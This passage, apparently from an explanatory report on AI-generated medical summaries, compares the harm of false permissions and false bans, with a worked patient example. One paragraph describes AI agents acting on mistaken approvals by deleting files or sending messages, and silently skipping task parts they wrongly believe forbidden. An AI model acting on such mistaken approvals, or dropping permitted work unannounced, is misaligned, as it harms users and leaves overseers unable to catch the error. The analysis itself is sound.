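A dropped exception can mislead like a reversal and be as hard to notice as an omission. If a summary says that adults may take two tablets but leaves out the leaflet's exception for liver disease, a patient with liver disease will read it as permission. The sentence comes almost word for word from the leaflet, and the summary doesn't mention liver disease, so the patient has no cue to look it up. In the decision example, this patient belongs in the "ban reversed" column, even if a study would count the error as an omission. Studies that treat all omissions alike probably underestimate the severity of dropped exceptions.

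### False permissions and false bans

Most of the examples so far involve a false permission, which leads people to do something harmful. A false ban can also do serious harm, by stopping people from doing something they need to do. The two best-known cases of reversed advice were false bans. One discouraged smokers from vaping to quit, and the other told patients with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food.

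*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, warns that an invented contraindication could change what a doctor prescribes. It gives no example, and only two of the studies measured hallucinations or errors. One of the emergency department summaries did contain such an error, an invented instruction to avoid morphine. A doctor who followed it might have left the patient without effective pain relief.

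Which error is worse depends on what each action does. Suppose a false permission and a false ban each change the behaviour of 60 patients:

- The false permission leads 60 patients to take a forbidden drug. If it seriously harms one in 50 of those who take it, the error causes 1.2 cases of serious harm on average.
- The false ban stops 60 patients from taking a recommended drug. If it would have prevented serious harm in one in 10, the error causes six cases.

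With these numbers, the false ban is five times as harmful. The result would reverse if the forbidden drug were more dangerous or the recommended one less useful. A system that treats every uncertain rule as a ban is therefore not necessarily safe.

Readers may also be quick to accept a false warning. In Spiro's experiment, participants found AI summaries that emphasized health harms more useful than ones that emphasized benefits. The experiment did not use false warnings, but the result gives some reason to expect that readers would find an invented one helpful.

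For AI agents, wrongly believing that an action is allowed is usually more dangerous than wrongly believing that it is forbidden. An agent that acts on a mistaken approval may delete files or send a message before anyone notices, whereas one that wrongly believes it needs approval can stop and ask, which delays the work but gives the user a chance to correct the mistake. However, an agent might also skip a part of the task it wrongly believes is forbidden without asking, which makes the error harder to notice.

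Patients are less likely to notice the error when a summary wrongly prohibits a drug than when it wrongly permits one. A drug they should have avoided may cause a reaction that a doctor can trace to it, but if they avoid a useful drug, they may get worse and both they and their doctor may blame the illness.
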